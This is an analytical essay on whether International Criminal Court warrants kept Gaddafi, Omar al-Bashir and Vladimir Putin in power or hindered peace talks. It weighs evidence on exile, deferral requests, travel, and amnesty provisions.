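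Defenders of the referral had a different answer to the critics. Opinio Juris' *Threat of Prosecution Plays a Role in Libyan Defection* (2011) argued that the critics overlooked the officials below Gaddafi, who now had a reason to abandon him before they ended up in the dock too. Libyan officials did defect in large numbers. But the defections started within days of the first shootings, and Kersten finds nothing that ties them to the Court rather than to fear of dying on the losing side. Most of Gaddafi's closest allies stayed with him. (Hillebrecht's finding that violence dipped after the Court's announcements is about how the troops behaved, and tells us little about Gaddafi's own plans.)

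### Kersten's reply

Kersten found no sign that the Court changed Gaddafi's mind. Gaddafi refused to step down throughout the war. He claimed in April that he had no official post to resign from, told President Jacob Zuma of South Africa in late May that he was not prepared to leave, and said in June that he would stay "dead or alive". In his will he wrote that he had refused many offers of a safe and comfortable life out of duty and honour.

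Kersten thinks the Court did affect the rebels. Several Libyans told him that the referral had made them feel the world was on their side, and that Gaddafi was now a wanted criminal rather than a party to a war. This made it easier to refuse talks. If so, the Court may have lengthened the war by making the rebels, whom it was not prosecuting, less willing to negotiate. The critics rarely consider this possibility.

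Even so, Kersten does not think the Court prevented a settlement, because he doubts one was possible. The rebel council refused to discuss any arrangement that kept Gaddafi or his sons in power. It probably could not have persuaded the militias to accept one either, since they did not take its orders and in July killed a rebel general they suspected of loyalty to the old regime. NATO's leading members also wanted Gaddafi gone. Ahmed Gebreel, who worked with the council, told Kersten that some of the countries bombing Libya had privately threatened to stop supporting the rebels if they accepted the African Union's mediation. The African Union, whose members were divided over Gaddafi, never decided what should happen to him.

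This is convincing about a negotiated peace, but it does not fully answer the critics. Sands and Diehl were writing about whether Gaddafi would leave Libya, which did not require a power-sharing deal. The same rebel official who told Kersten that sharing power was out of the question also said that the council would have negotiated safe passage for the family. The rebels' refusal to share power therefore explains why the African Union's plan failed, but not why Gaddafi stayed. The evidence for why he stayed is what he said and did.

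Gaddafi's public defiance should be discounted somewhat, because even a ruler who planned to leave would vow to stay to avoid losing his army. It is more telling that Kersten found no occasion on which Gaddafi made the Court an obstacle to talks or asked for protection from it. Joseph Kony, by contrast, reportedly questioned lawyers about the Court before he gave up on the Juba talks. If Gaddafi had wanted to leave Libya and feared only The Hague, he would presumably have had his envoys raise it.

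The Gaddafis may have had a way to avoid prosecution. After the warrants were issued, Gaddafi's son Saif said in an interview that unnamed governments were offering a deal under the table and promising to "take care of the court". Nobody has confirmed this, and Saif had an interest in making the Court look like a tool of NATO. He called the Court a joke, and did not say that his father wanted the deal but could not trust it.

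### What Gaddafi would probably have done without a warrant

On the numbers used earlier, the critics' argument applies to rulers whose chance of winning is between about 20 and 60 percent. During the stalemate of June and July, Gaddafi could reasonably have put his chances in that range, because he still held the capital and could see that NATO governments were tiring of the war. So one cannot dismiss the argument by saying that he expected to win anyway.

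But those numbers were for a ruler who valued exile at 60 and defeat at 0. Gaddafi's words and conduct suggest that he thought less of exile and was less afraid of dying in Libya. If he put exile at 30 and defeat at 25, with victory still at 100, he would fight with any chance of winning above about 7 percent, even if a host could guarantee his safety for life. The asset freeze would have lowered the value of exile further, since a former ruler without money depends entirely on his host. The freeze was part of the same resolution as the referral, but it had nothing to do with prosecution.

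The suspects' movements when the regime collapsed support this reading. The judges had issued warrants for Gaddafi, his son Saif and Senussi. After Tripoli fell, Senussi escaped to Mauritania, and rebels caught Saif in the southern desert in November, apparently on his way out of the country. Gaddafi's wife, his daughter and three of his other sons had crossed into Algeria or Niger by September. The warrants therefore did not keep the other two suspects from trying to leave, and Gaddafi went to Sirte even though there was a route south.

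Gaddafi would probably have fought on without the warrant, at least until August. It is less clear whether he would have done so in his last weeks, when he had almost no chance left and, according to Dhao, said that no country would take him.

Krcmaric could accept all this and still object that removing the warrant would change little, because on his theory a culpable leader distrusts exile whether or not a court has named him. The relevant comparison would be a world without the trend since 1998 toward prosecuting leaders, which Gaddafi had followed closely. He had given Idi Amin his first refuge in 1979, before Amin moved to Saudi Arabia, and had trained Charles Taylor's fighters, so he knew that exile had protected Amin but not Taylor. The Libyan evidence doesn't show what he would have done if Taylor had still been living safely in Nigeria. Gaddafi vowed to die in Libya before the referral,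 but Taylor's trial had already begun by then.

### Why the Security Council did not defer the case

The preamble to Resolution 1970 mentioned Article 16 to reassure governments that feared the referral would obstruct a settlement. In July the African Union asked the Security Council to use Article 16 to suspend the Libyan case. It also told its members not to carry out the warrant against Gaddafi, which in principle meant they could again host him. Kersten found no evidence that the Council ever considered the request.

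The Security Council had clear reasons not to defer the case against Gaddafi. Britain, France and the United States could each veto a deferral, and all three were at war with him and had said publicly that he must go. Their officials were also using the Court to frighten the people around him. In May the American ambassador to the UN warned them of the dangers of tying their fate to his, and a deferral would have removed that threat. Human rights groups opposed one too. Above all, the Council had nothing to gain from a deferral. Gaddafi had not asked for one or agreed to leave in return, and the African Union, which did ask, could not promise his departure.

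A deferral would have been of little use to Gaddafi anyway, since it lasts only a year. Kersten adds that a leader who needs the Security Council to renew his protection every year has an incentive to remain dangerous, because the Council has less reason to renew it once he is harmless.

### The other suspects

Saif's warrant may have narrowed the diplomatic options more than any other. In April, go-betweens had proposed that his father step down and that Saif take over until elections. Staff at the Court told Kersten that some of the intervening governments were disappointed when the judges named him. But many Libyans who had hoped Saif would reform the country had already given up on him because of his speech in February, which he gave almost a week before the referral.

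A militia from the town of Zintan held Saif after his capture and refused to hand him over to either the Court or the government in Tripoli. Philippe Sands, now acting for Libya, argued before the judges that Libya should try Saif itself, and lost. A Tripoli court still sentenced Saif to death in his absence in July 2015. He went free under an amnesty in 2017, and his lawyers then argued to the Court that the Tripoli trial ruled out another. The Court rejected that argument in 2019, but nobody arrested him, and he later tried to run for president. On 3 February 2026 gunmen killed him in Libya. Kersten, interviewed for *Gaddafi’s death, the last nail in an ICC coffin* (2026), thinks the Court never pressed hard for Saif's surrender and wonders how strong its case was.

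Senussi was the only one of the three to reach refuge abroad, but in September 2012 Mauritania handed him over to Libya, to the people who had most reason to want revenge. The Court gave up his case in July 2014 because Libya was prosecuting him itself, and the Tripoli court sentenced both him and Saif to death.

The Court has since issued warrants for other Libyans, mostly over killings and abuses after 2011. Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a commander in the east whose men had filmed him shooting prisoners, died in an attack in Benghazi in 2021 while still wanted. Italy arrested the prison official Osama Njeem in January 2025 and flew him home two days later. Germany became the first country to deliver a Libyan suspect when it sent Khaled El Hishri to The Hague in December 2025, over alleged crimes in a Tripoli prison that began years after Gaddafi's death.

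## Sudan 2009 to 2019: Omar al-Bashir

Omar al-Bashir of Sudan remained president for ten years under a warrant, while Gaddafi spent less than four months under one. This makes Bashir the obvious example of a ruler whom a warrant may have kept in office. Because he had already ruled for twenty years when the judges issued it, the strength of the example depends on whether he would have retired around 2010 if he had not feared arrest.

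### From the referral to the second warrant

Rebels in Darfur, in western Sudan, took up arms in 2003. The army and its allied Janjaweed militias responded by killing civilians and driving them from their villages. The UN estimates that about 300,000 people died and 2.5 million were displaced. The Security Council referred Darfur to the Court in March 2005, in Resolution 1593. Sudan kept the Court's investigators out, so they gathered evidence on 35 missions to 18 other countries, according to *Omar al-Bashir and the burden of the ICC*, published in early 2019.

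The first warrants, in 2007, named the militia leader Ali Kushayb and Ahmed Haroun, the minister who had coordinated the campaign. Bashir vowed never to hand a Sudanese to a foreign court. In July 2008 the prosecutor, Luis Moreno-Ocampo, asked for a warrant against Bashir. The judges granted it on 4 March 2009 for war crimes and crimes against humanity, but left out genocide because they thought the evidence too weak. Moreno-Ocampo appealed. The appeals judges decided that the first panel had demanded too much proof for such an early stage, and a second warrant in July 2010 added genocide.

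Bashir responded to the first warrant by expelling 13 foreign aid agencies, which his government accused of helping the Court. International Crisis Group's *Sudan* (2009) warned that restrictions on aid had put several million displaced people and others at risk. The timing supports the warrant's critics, since it leaves little doubt that the warrant prompted the expulsions. But this harm came from retaliation, and it would have been the same if Bashir had retired a year later.

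### Whether he meant to retire

On the numbers used earlier, the warrant should have made no difference to Bashir in 2010. He controlled the army and the election, and a ruler with a 90 percent chance of keeping power stays even if exile is completely safe. The critics' argument can apply to a ruler this secure only if he was already inclined to leave. Suppose Bashir, then 66, valued a quiet retirement in Khartoum at 95, against 100 for staying in power. With a 90 percent chance of success, staying was worth 90, so without a warrant he would have retired. If the warrant created a 20 percent chance that a successor would send him to The Hague, retirement was worth only 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 10 = 78, and he would have stayed.

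There is some evidence that Bashir was inclined to step down. In *Omar al-Bashir*, de Waal (2020) writes that after the warrant Bashir abandoned any discussion of stepping down before the 2010 elections, because he feared that any successor would hand him over. De Waal advised the African Union's panel on Sudan from 2009 to 2011, so he was well placed to hear this, but he does not say who told him. The journalist Rob Crilly similarly wrote in the *Telegraph* in April 2010 that, before the warrant, Bashir had told regional leaders and confidants he was ready to retire to a new villa in the north of Khartoum.

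Kevin Jon Heller, a law professor, doubted that Bashir had been ready to step down before the warrant in *Bashir Was Ready to Step Down Before the Arrest Warrant?* (Opinio Juris, 2010). Crilly replied that Bashir had said so at least three times and that his sources were "rock solid", but did not name them. Heller then argued that if Bashir had really offered to go, the prosecutor's office would have been willing not to charge him. That is a weak objection, since the office had said in 2007 that peace was a matter for other institutions, and a promise from one prosecutor would not have protected Bashir for long. Heller's other doubt, that Bashir may not have meant it, is harder to dismiss because of what Bashir said and did over the following decade.

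| When | Statement | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Before March 2009 | Bashir was ready to retire, according to Crilly | He ran in April 2010 and won |
| March 2013 | Bashir said he would leave when his term ended in 2015 | He accepted his party's nomination in October 2014 and won in April 2015 |
| November 2017 | Bashir, who had said he would leave in 2020, backed a provincial governor to succeed him | He accepted the nomination for 2020 in August 2018 |
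| February 2019 | His intelligence chief announced that he would not run in 2020 | He told his party the same day that the intelligence chief had overstated the matter |

Bashir twice promised in public to leave office and twice stayed, so what he said in private in 2008 may have been no more sincere. In *Sudan's Bashir confirms 2015 retirement*, Allison (2013) discussed three theories about why he made the first public promise, which were illness (he had had throat surgery), pressure from rival factions, and a wish to calm protesters. None of them involved the Court. By June 2013 Bashir was saying that the party would decide, and Sudan Tribune's *Sudan's ex-VP hints at Bashir's intention to step down* (2013) reported that several officials had played down his promise.

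The critics can read the same record differently. Perhaps Bashir was tired and wanted to step down, but feared prosecution in The Hague each time the date approached. His opponents also thought he was running to avoid the Court. In Radio Dabanga's *Al Bashir nomination complicates Sudan's crises* (2014), an alliance of opposition parties called the nomination an attempt to protect him from it. Four years later al-Tayeb Zain al-Abdin, an Islamist professor who opposed another term, said much the same in Middle East Eye's *Omar al-Bashir's nomination draws fire from all sides in Sudan*. But these opponents were trying to discredit him as a candidate, and saying he was running to avoid jail was a good way to do it.

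Sadiq al-Mahdi's proposal is better evidence because he stood to lose from it. Bashir had overthrown him as prime minister in 1989, yet in mid-2018 al-Mahdi suggested that Bashir step down in return for a one-year freeze of the case. The proposal nearly split the opposition. Al-Mahdi evidently believed that the warrant was one reason Bashir stayed in office and that relief from it might persuade him to go. But only the Security Council could have granted the freeze, and al-Mahdi withdrew the idea as soon as the ruling party nominated Bashir again. Bashir therefore never received a real offer that would have tested the claim.

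### The other reasons he stayed

Long-serving autocrats tend to stay in power. If a ruler like Bashir had a 5 percent chance of losing power each year, he would have a 60 percent chance of lasting another ten years. Paul Biya of Cameroon, Teodoro Obiang of Equatorial Guinea and Yoweri Museveni of Uganda had all ruled for longer than Bashir by 2009. All three were still in office in 2019, and none faced an ICC warrant. In 2008, before the prosecutor had named Bashir, one would have guessed that he would rule for another ten years.

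Bashir also had oil money, which paid for a large security apparatus and the loyalty of provincial leaders. Sudan began exporting oil in 1999, and by the late 2000s oil provided around half of the government's revenue. His rivals were divided. The main opposition candidates pulled out of the 2010 presidential race, and most opposition parties boycotted the one in 2015. Inside the regime, Bashir played the army, the Islamists and the intelligence service off against each other, and later added the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary force that grew out of the Janjaweed.

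Bashir also had reasons besides the warrant to fear a successor. He had taken power in a coup, which can carry the death penalty under Sudanese law, and a new government could try him for that without the Court. A loyal successor could have protected him from both that trial and transfer to The Hague. The warrant therefore added to his danger mainly if a friendly successor might give in to foreign pressure, as Nigeria had over Charles Taylor. This was a reasonable fear in 2010, because Sudan was under American sanctions and deep in debt.

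### Letting the South go

In January 2011 the people of southern Sudan voted almost unanimously to secede, and South Sudan became independent that July, taking about three quarters of Sudan's oil output with it. Few leaders under a warrant have conceded as much as Bashir, who had promised in Juba, the southern capital, to respect the vote and who attended the independence ceremony.

Bashir let the referendum go ahead six months after the Court's judges issued a warrant for genocide, though he could have cancelled it and returned to a war that had killed perhaps two million people since 1983. This concession counts against the broad version of the critics' argument, that a wanted leader has no reason to compromise and so keeps fighting.

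Bashir's acceptance of southern secession doesn't count against the narrower claim that warrants discourage leaders from leaving office, because he remained president. In the choice formula, a warrant lowers the value of leaving office, so a settlement that keeps the ruler in power is worth as much to him after a warrant as before. Secession also helped Bashir politically by removing the southern party, his strongest partner and rival in government. He had agreed to the referendum in the 2005 peace agreement, less than three months before the Security Council referred Darfur to the Court, and Sudan's army had failed to win the war in the South after two decades of fighting.

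The warrant may have made Bashir slightly more willing to let the South secede. In February 2009 International Crisis Group's *The Politics of Ending Impunity* had argued that the Security Council should consider a deferral if Khartoum improved security in Darfur, negotiated seriously and fully carried out the 2005 agreement. Bashir therefore had some reason to hope that a peaceful separation would help him. The United States also offered to remove Sudan from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. By the time of the independence ceremony, his army was fighting rebels in South Kordofan, a state on the new border whose governor was Ahmed Haroun. The American offer lapsed, and Bashir did not get a deferral.

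While under a warrant, Bashir was willing to give up territory for peace, but not his office. That fits the critics' theory that warrants make leaders fight on rather than step down, but almost all autocrats who never faced a court were also unwilling to give up office.

### The African Union's request

In July 2008, a week after the prosecutor asked for a warrant for Bashir, the African Union asked the Security Council to suspend the case under Article 16. The African Union feared that charging him would derail the peace process in Darfur, according to The Conversation. The Council mentioned the request in a resolution about peacekeepers later that month, and the United States abstained even on that. The Council never voted on a deferral.

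Britain, France and the United States could each have vetoed a suspension, and they wanted concessions in return for allowing one. President Nicolas Sarkozy of France suggested in September 2008 that a suspension might be possible if Sudan changed its policy in Darfur and removed Haroun from the government. Bashir instead made Haroun governor of South Kordofan in 2009. The Crisis Group noted a flurry of peace initiatives and a ceasefire declaration after the prosecutor's request, but judged that violence in Darfur was as bad as it had been in years.

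The African Union did not ask Bashir to step down in exchange for the deferral. Its leaders, many of them presidents themselves, objected on principle to the prosecution of a serving president. A deferral on those terms would have let him rule without a warrant for a year at a time, and would have provided little evidence of whether he would retire.

At a summit that Gaddafi hosted in Sirte in July 2009, the African Union decided that its members would not help to arrest Bashir. More than half of them had joined the Court and had a legal duty to help. Chad, Kenya and Malawi, all members of the Court, received him over the next two years. But Malawi's next president, Joyce Banda, gave up hosting the 2012 summit rather than welcome him.

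### Johannesburg, June 2015

By 2019 Bashir had travelled to at least 33 countries since the warrant, and none had arrested him. He came closest to arrest at an African Union summit in Johannesburg in June 2015. South Africa was a member of the International Criminal Court and had independent judges, and a local human rights group asked the country's High Court to order his arrest. The judges ordered the government to keep him in the country while they heard the case. The next day they ruled that the government had to detain him, but he had already flown out of a military airbase.

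South Africa argued that its duties to the African Union prevented an arrest. Johan van der Vyver, a law professor, writes that the government escorted Bashir out of the country in contempt of a South African court. In 2017 the ICC judges found that South Africa had broken its obligations, but they did not refer it to the Security Council, which had ignored earlier reports of this kind. South Africa responded mainly by announcing that it would leave the ICC, but it reversed that decision after the High Court found the announcement unconstitutional.

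Reuters' *Bashir's flight shows ICC's weakness as it ventures into tougher cases* (2015) treated Bashir's departure from Johannesburg as evidence of weak enforcement. The episode can support critics who say warrants keep leaders in office as easily as it refutes them. Bashir was safe in Johannesburg because he was a president, and a retired ruler has much less to offer a host, so weak enforcement against presidents makes office even safer relative to retirement. On the other hand, a court this weak might hardly frighten a president into staying in office.

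Bashir could not travel entirely at ease. In July 2013 he left a health summit in Nigeria early after local rights groups called for his arrest. His spokesman said he had business in Khartoum, according to John Campbell, a former American ambassador to Nigeria.

### The overthrow

The loss of the South's oil slowly undid the arrangement that had kept Bashir in power. By late 2018 Sudan was short of bread, fuel and foreign currency, and protests over prices spread across the country in December. The warrant was almost ten years old and had not changed, so it cannot explain the timing of his fall.

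The fullest account of the coup is a special report by Reuters, which interviewed a dozen people with direct knowledge of it. The United Arab Emirates had sent billions of dollars on the understanding that Bashir would remove Islamists from his government. He did not, and in December 2018 the Emirates stopped supplying fuel. In mid-February 2019 the Emirates and Salah Gosh, the intelligence chief, proposed a dignified exit in which Bashir would stay on for a transitional period before elections. Gosh announced on 22 February that Bashir would give up the party leadership and not run again, but Bashir contradicted him within hours.

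The critics might say that Bashir turned down the plan because of the warrant. The plan, as Reuters describes it, did not cover what would happen to him afterwards. Around the same time, the Crisis Group urged the Security Council to defer the case so that he could leave office, but the Council did nothing. The Sudanese-born businessman Mo Ibrahim said that the Court should drop the charges if that would avert a civil war. But Bashir also seems to have thought he was winning. On the night of 10 April, Gosh assured him that a protest camp outside the defence ministry posed no threat, and he went to bed. In the morning, soldiers had replaced his guards, and officers told him that the army, police and intelligence chiefs had removed him.

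About a week earlier, according to CMI, a Norwegian research institute, Bashir had apparently told his security forces to crush the protests at all costs. The theory of gambling for resurrection predicts this behaviour in a leader who cannot safely retire. The order failed because none of the generals who removed Bashir was under a warrant, and by abandoning him they could keep their positions and regain the Gulf's money. Ten days after the coup, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates announced $3 billion in aid.

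According to Reuters, the generals said they acted because Bashir had lost control of the country. The warrant appears in its account only as one of the dangers he had survived, and nothing there suggests that the generals considered it when they decided to act.

### Jailed at home

The warrant did affect how the generals dealt with Bashir. Uganda said it would consider giving him asylum, as it had said of Gaddafi, but the new rulers kept him in Khartoum's Kober prison, where he had jailed his own opponents, and said they would not extradite him. Many of them had served in Darfur. Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, who led the RSF and became deputy head of the ruling council, had commanded a Janjaweed brigade there. De Waal lists this history among the reasons the army might resist a transfer. A trial in The Hague could have produced testimony about the generals themselves.

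Trying Bashir in Sudan for other crimes was safer for them. In December 2019 a court in Khartoum sentenced him to two years in a rehabilitation facility for money laundering, and in 2020 another began trying him for the 1989 coup.

Sudan's civilian and military leaders shared power from August 2019 and promised several times to cooperate with the Court. In February 2020 a member of the ruling council said that Sudan had agreed to hand Bashir over (Arab News, *Sudan to hand Bashir to ICC for Darfur crimes*, 2020). Redie Bereketeab, a researcher at the Nordic Africa Institute (2020), attributed this to international pressure and the threat of economic collapse. De Waal attributes it more specifically to the demands of Darfur's rebels in peace talks and Sudan's wish to get off the American terrorism list. A peace agreement that October repeated the promise to cooperate. In December the United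 States took Sudan off the list, mainly in return for compensation to victims of terrorism, which removed much of Sudan's reason to keep that promise.

Kushayb had given himself up in June 2020, but the government did not hand over Bashir. In August 2021 the cabinet decided to hand over the wanted officials, but the foreign minister, Mariam al-Mahdi, gave no date, according to Oman Observer's *Sudan to handover Bashir to ICC*. The decision still needed the agreement of the ruling council, which included the generals. The generals seized full power two months later, and the military has since declined to surrender anyone.

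If de Waal is right, Bashir feared in 2010 that a successor would send him to The Hague. None has, even though the transitional government promised to, and Sudan has since had a second coup and a civil war. His successors instead imprisoned him for offences unrelated to the Court's case. A ruler looking at his case would learn that losing power is dangerous, and that the immediate danger comes from his own generals. This Is Africa argued in 2019 that trying Bashir in The Hague would give Syria's Bashar al-Assad one more reason to hold on to power, but Bashir's imprisonment in Kober would have been a warning too.

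War broke out between the army and the RSF in April 2023 and stopped the coup trial. The army said it had moved Bashir to a military hospital just before the fighting began. Haroun walked out of the prison after an attack on it. In September 2026 Bashir, 82, was in custody at a military hospital in Omdurman, across the Nile from Khartoum, according to his lawyer in Sudan Tribune's *Sudan military gives initial approval for Bashir medical travel, lawyer says* (2026). The lawyer said the military had given initial approval for him to have medical tests abroad. If he travels to a member country of the Court, that country would have a duty to arrest him. Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Turkey are not members.

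A transfer looks unlikely while the war lasts. Africa Intelligence's *Former key figures of Bashir era come together under Abdel Fattah al-Burhan* (2026) reports that the army chief, who has ruled since 2019, now relies on senior officials from Bashir's government to sustain the war. Associated Press' *Sudan's military again detains International Criminal Court fugitive Haroun, lawyers say* (2026) reports that the army detained Haroun again in November, but that his lawyers attributed this to podcast remarks about his party's ties with the military. According to The National's *Sudanese rights groups call for arrest of Al Bashir and close aide* (2026), Sudanese rights groups were petitioning ten days later for both men to stand trial in The Hague.

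## Russia since 2023: Vladimir Putin

The Security Council had referred Sudan and Libya to the Court. Russia could have vetoed a referral of its own war, but Ukraine had accepted the Court's jurisdiction by declaration in 2014 and 2015, so the prosecutor did not need the Council. In March 2023 Vladimir Putin became the first leader of a permanent Security Council member to face a warrant. Unlike Gaddafi, he had no rebels closing in on him, and nobody had offered him exile.

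The warrant could still prolong the war in Ukraine, either by giving Putin a reason to stay in office or by keeping him away from talks that could end the fighting. These two claims need separate evidence, because a ruler can make peace without leaving office.

### The warrant and Putin's travels

The judges issued warrants for Putin and Maria Lvova-Belova, his commissioner for children's rights, on 17 March 2023. They are wanted for the war crime of unlawfully deporting and transferring children from occupied parts of Ukraine to Russia. The prosecutor said then that at least hundreds of children had been taken from orphanages and care homes, and Ukraine has since identified more than 19,000. Putin had signed a decree in 2022 that made it easier to give such children Russian citizenship. The judges kept the warrants secret to protect victims and witnesses, but announced that they existed,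 hoping this would help prevent further deportations.

South Africa was the first member state that had to decide whether to arrest Putin. He was due in Johannesburg in August 2023 for a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies, and South African courts had already condemned the government for letting Bashir escape. An opposition party asked the courts to order Putin's arrest. President Cyril Ramaphosa told the judges that arresting him would be a declaration of war, and in July the two governments agreed that Putin would not attend.

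The table lists some of the trips he has made or missed since the warrant.

| When | Meeting | Host a member of the Court? | What Putin did |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | BRICS summit, Johannesburg | yes | spoke by video |
| September 2023 | G20 summit, New Delhi | no | sent his foreign minister |
| September 2024 | State visit, Mongolia | yes | went |
| November 2024 | G20 summit, Rio de Janeiro | yes | sent his foreign minister |
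| May 2025 | Talks with Ukraine, Istanbul | no | sent a delegation |
| July 2025 | BRICS summit, Rio de Janeiro | yes | spoke by video |
| August 2025 | Summit with Trump, Alaska | no | went |
| October 2025 | State visit, Tajikistan | yes | went |
| November 2026 | Summit with Trump and Xi, Shenzhen | no | went |

The warrant explains some of Putin's absences from summits. Before the 2025 summit in Rio, a Kremlin aide said Putin was staying away because of the Court. But Putin also missed the 2023 G20 summit in India, which is not a member of the Court, and the 2022 one in Indonesia, before the warrant was issued. He has visited members that depend on Russia, including Mongolia, which buys nearly all its fuel from Russia and received him with an honour guard.

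In the *Finding under Art. 87(7) of the Rome Statute*, the judges faulted Mongolia for not arresting Putin and for not promptly telling the Court what it intended to do. They referred the matter to the assembly of member states. Putin went to Tajikistan thirteen months after his visit to Mongolia. The lawyer Gleb Bogush (2026), in *Did the International Criminal Court Just Ease Restrictions on Putin?*, calls the limits on travel the only real consequence that sitting leaders under a warrant face.

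### Whether the warrant keeps him in office

Putin had arranged to stay in power well before the ICC issued a warrant for him. Constitutional amendments in 2020 excluded his earlier terms from the term limit, so he could run again in 2024 and 2030 and remain president until 2036, when he will turn 84. In December 2020 he also signed a law giving former presidents and their families lifelong immunity from criminal prosecution in Russia. Removing that immunity requires the lower house of parliament to accuse the former president of treason or another grave crime, the two highest courts to approve, and the upper house to vote in favour by two thirds.

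Both changes came more than two years before the warrant, and the immunity law protects Putin only from Russian courts. The Court had been looking at Ukraine since 2014, so the Kremlin knew about it, but the law deals with domestic dangers. Putin understood those well. His first decree as acting president, on the last day of 1999, guaranteed Boris Yeltsin's immunity. He kept that promise, and he knew Yeltsin had depended on him to do so.

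The argument that a warrant kept Bashir in office rests on reports that he had planned to retire. Nobody has published similar reports about Putin, so he probably would have run in 2024 even without a warrant.

A warrant could indirectly discourage a secure ruler from making peace, because it would make being overthrown worse for him. Suppose Putin values staying in power at 100 and thinks a disappointing peace would raise his chance of being overthrown from 5 to 15 percent. If he could expect a safe retirement afterwards, worth 60, the extra risk lowers his expected payoff by a tenth of 40, or 4 points. If he would end up in The Hague, worth 10, it lowers his payoff by a tenth of 90, or 9 points. The fear of trial then more than doubles his expected loss from peace, although he never considered leaving. Goemans made a similar argument about leaders who fear punishment after a poor settlement.

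This reasoning rests on the assumption that a deposed Putin could expect to live in comfort if there were no warrant. Whoever overthrew him might well imprison or kill him, and he would then lose 9 or 10 points from the bad peace with or without the Court. The one serious challenge to his rule since the warrant came from his own side, when the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin sent troops towards Moscow in June 2023. Prigozhin's quarrel was with the defence ministry, and he died in a plane crash two months later. Russia's constitution forbids extraditing its citizens, but so did Yugoslavia's when Serbia's government sent Slobodan Milošević to The Hague in 2001.

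### A tribunal that waits for him to leave

The Court cannot try Putin for starting the war, so Ukraine and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, are setting up a special tribunal for aggression. The tribunal's prosecutor may investigate a serving president, prime minister or foreign minister, but the case then has to wait until that person leaves office.

The founders had legal reasons for this. EJIL: Talk!'s *Personal Immunities Redux Before a Special Tribunal* notes that most earlier tribunals that disregarded immunity followed an unconditional surrender, as in Germany and Japan, or rested on the Security Council's binding powers, as with Yugoslavia and Rwanda. The court that tried Charles Taylor was an exception. A tribunal for Ukraine has neither basis. Bogush adds that many of the states involved insisted on protecting serving leaders.

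The rule means that the case has no consequences for a president while he stays in office but resumes if he retires. The tribunal can also try people in their absence, which the Court cannot do. It could therefore convict Putin soon after he retired, even if he never left Russia, but it would never try him if he remained president until he died.

The tribunal probably gives Putin little extra reason to stay in office, because he already faces the Court's warrant. Suppose, using invented numbers, that he values a safe retirement at 60 and ending up in The Hague at 10, and that retiring carries a 10 percent risk of The Hague. Retirement is then worth 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 10 = 55. If the tribunal raises the risk to 15 percent, retirement is worth 52.5. That difference would sway only a ruler who was already close to leaving. The tribunal might matter more to a foreign minister or prime minister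 who faces no Court warrant and could lose office next month. Staying in office would not protect generals, because the tribunal can try them while they serve.

The same rule makes the tribunal less of an obstacle to talks than the Court. Since the tribunal cannot proceed against Putin while he is president, no country will have to arrest him on its behalf if he comes to negotiate. The Court's warrant legally applies whether or not he is president, so it gives him no incentive to stay in office, but it makes it difficult to hold a summit with him in much of Europe.

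### Whether it keeps him from the talks

Ignazio Cassis, the Swiss foreign minister, said in August 2025 that Switzerland could host Putin for peace talks despite the warrant (Reuters, *Switzerland ready to host Putin for any Geneva peace talks, minister says*, 2025). Emmanuel Macron had suggested that Putin meet Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, in Geneva. Laurent Goetschel, director of the peace research foundation Swisspeace, told Swissinfo that warring parties facing the threat of arrest are not very willing to negotiate (*ICC ruling limits Switzerland over Putin arrest warrant*, 2026).

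That is plausible in general, and it fits Prorok's account of rebel leaders who stay away from talks, but it does not fit Putin's conduct very well. In May 2025 Zelensky went to Turkey and offered to meet him there. Turkey is not a member of the Court and has good relations with Moscow, so Putin could have gone without any risk of arrest. He sent a delegation led by an aide instead. Three months later he flew to Alaska to meet Donald Trump in the United States, which is not a member either.

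Trump called off another planned meeting with Putin, in Budapest in October 2025, because Russia would not agree to stop the fighting along the existing front line. The Court played no part in the cancellation. Hungary was still a member, but its government had announced that it would leave and had promised to let Putin in.

The warrant rules out some venues, but many others remain, including Turkey, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and China. The loss of Geneva or Vienna could matter if Ukraine or its European allies insisted on meeting in Europe. The warrant may also matter politically, because European leaders who want to meet Putin have to defend meeting a man their own police are bound to arrest. There is no sign yet that a meeting both presidents wanted failed for lack of a venue.

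### The amnesty clause

In November 2025 the press obtained a 28-point American peace plan, which American and Russian envoys had worked on together. It promised all parties "full amnesty for their actions during the war". Many commentators took this for a concession to Putin, but an American official told the *Wall Street Journal* that Ukraine had asked for the wording, to replace a point requiring an audit of the foreign aid it had received. Rustem Umerov, Ukraine's chief negotiator, denied this. If the official was right, the clause is poor evidence of what Putin wanted.

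The amnesty clause would not have freed Putin from the warrant, because national amnesties do not bind the Court. Ukraine, a member since January 2025, would still have had to cooperate with the Court. The amnesty might have done more harm to the aggression tribunal, whose authority comes largely from Ukraine's right to try crimes committed on its territory.

Ukraine and European governments objected to the amnesty clause, and it soon disappeared. Within days the Europeans circulated a counter-draft that replaced it with a sentence about the suffering of victims. The 20-point version that Zelensky made public in late December contained no amnesty. Russia rejected much of that text, but it objected mainly to the terms on Western troops and on the Donbas region, which it wanted Ukraine to give up entirely. If Putin had been holding out for protection from prosecution in The Hague, he would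 presumably have made more of the missing clause.

One could answer that Putin had no reason to push for an amnesty because he knew it would not bind the Court. If so, his silence shows only that he understood the Rome Statute. Only the Security Council can give him protection that the Court must respect.

### The decision of 9 June 2026

A member state that was thinking of hosting Putin asked the Court what it could lawfully do. The judges blacked out its name, but Swiss broadcaster SRF found that it was Switzerland, according to Swissinfo. The state relied on Article 97 of the Rome Statute, which requires a member that has problems carrying out a request from the Court to consult it without delay.

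The judges answered on 9 June 2026. Maia writes that they first narrowed the Article 97 procedure. A state may consult them only about a real and concrete difficulty with a particular request, not to get general legal advice or advance permission to disobey, and its duty to arrest continues while it consults. They then found that a state hosting peace talks outside the United Nations has no competing legal duty, so in principle nothing excuses a failure to arrest. But if the UN has formally convened a peace conference on a member's territory, and the wanted person attends in an official capacity as head of state or government, the host may also have obligations under the UN Charter. The Court could take those into account if it later had to decide whether the host had broken the Rome Statute.

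The reasoning depends on Article 103 of the UN Charter, under which a state's Charter duties prevail over its duties under other treaties. The judges also relied on the ordinary rule that a treaty should be read together with other international law that binds its members. They did not accept that Putin has any immunity before the Court.

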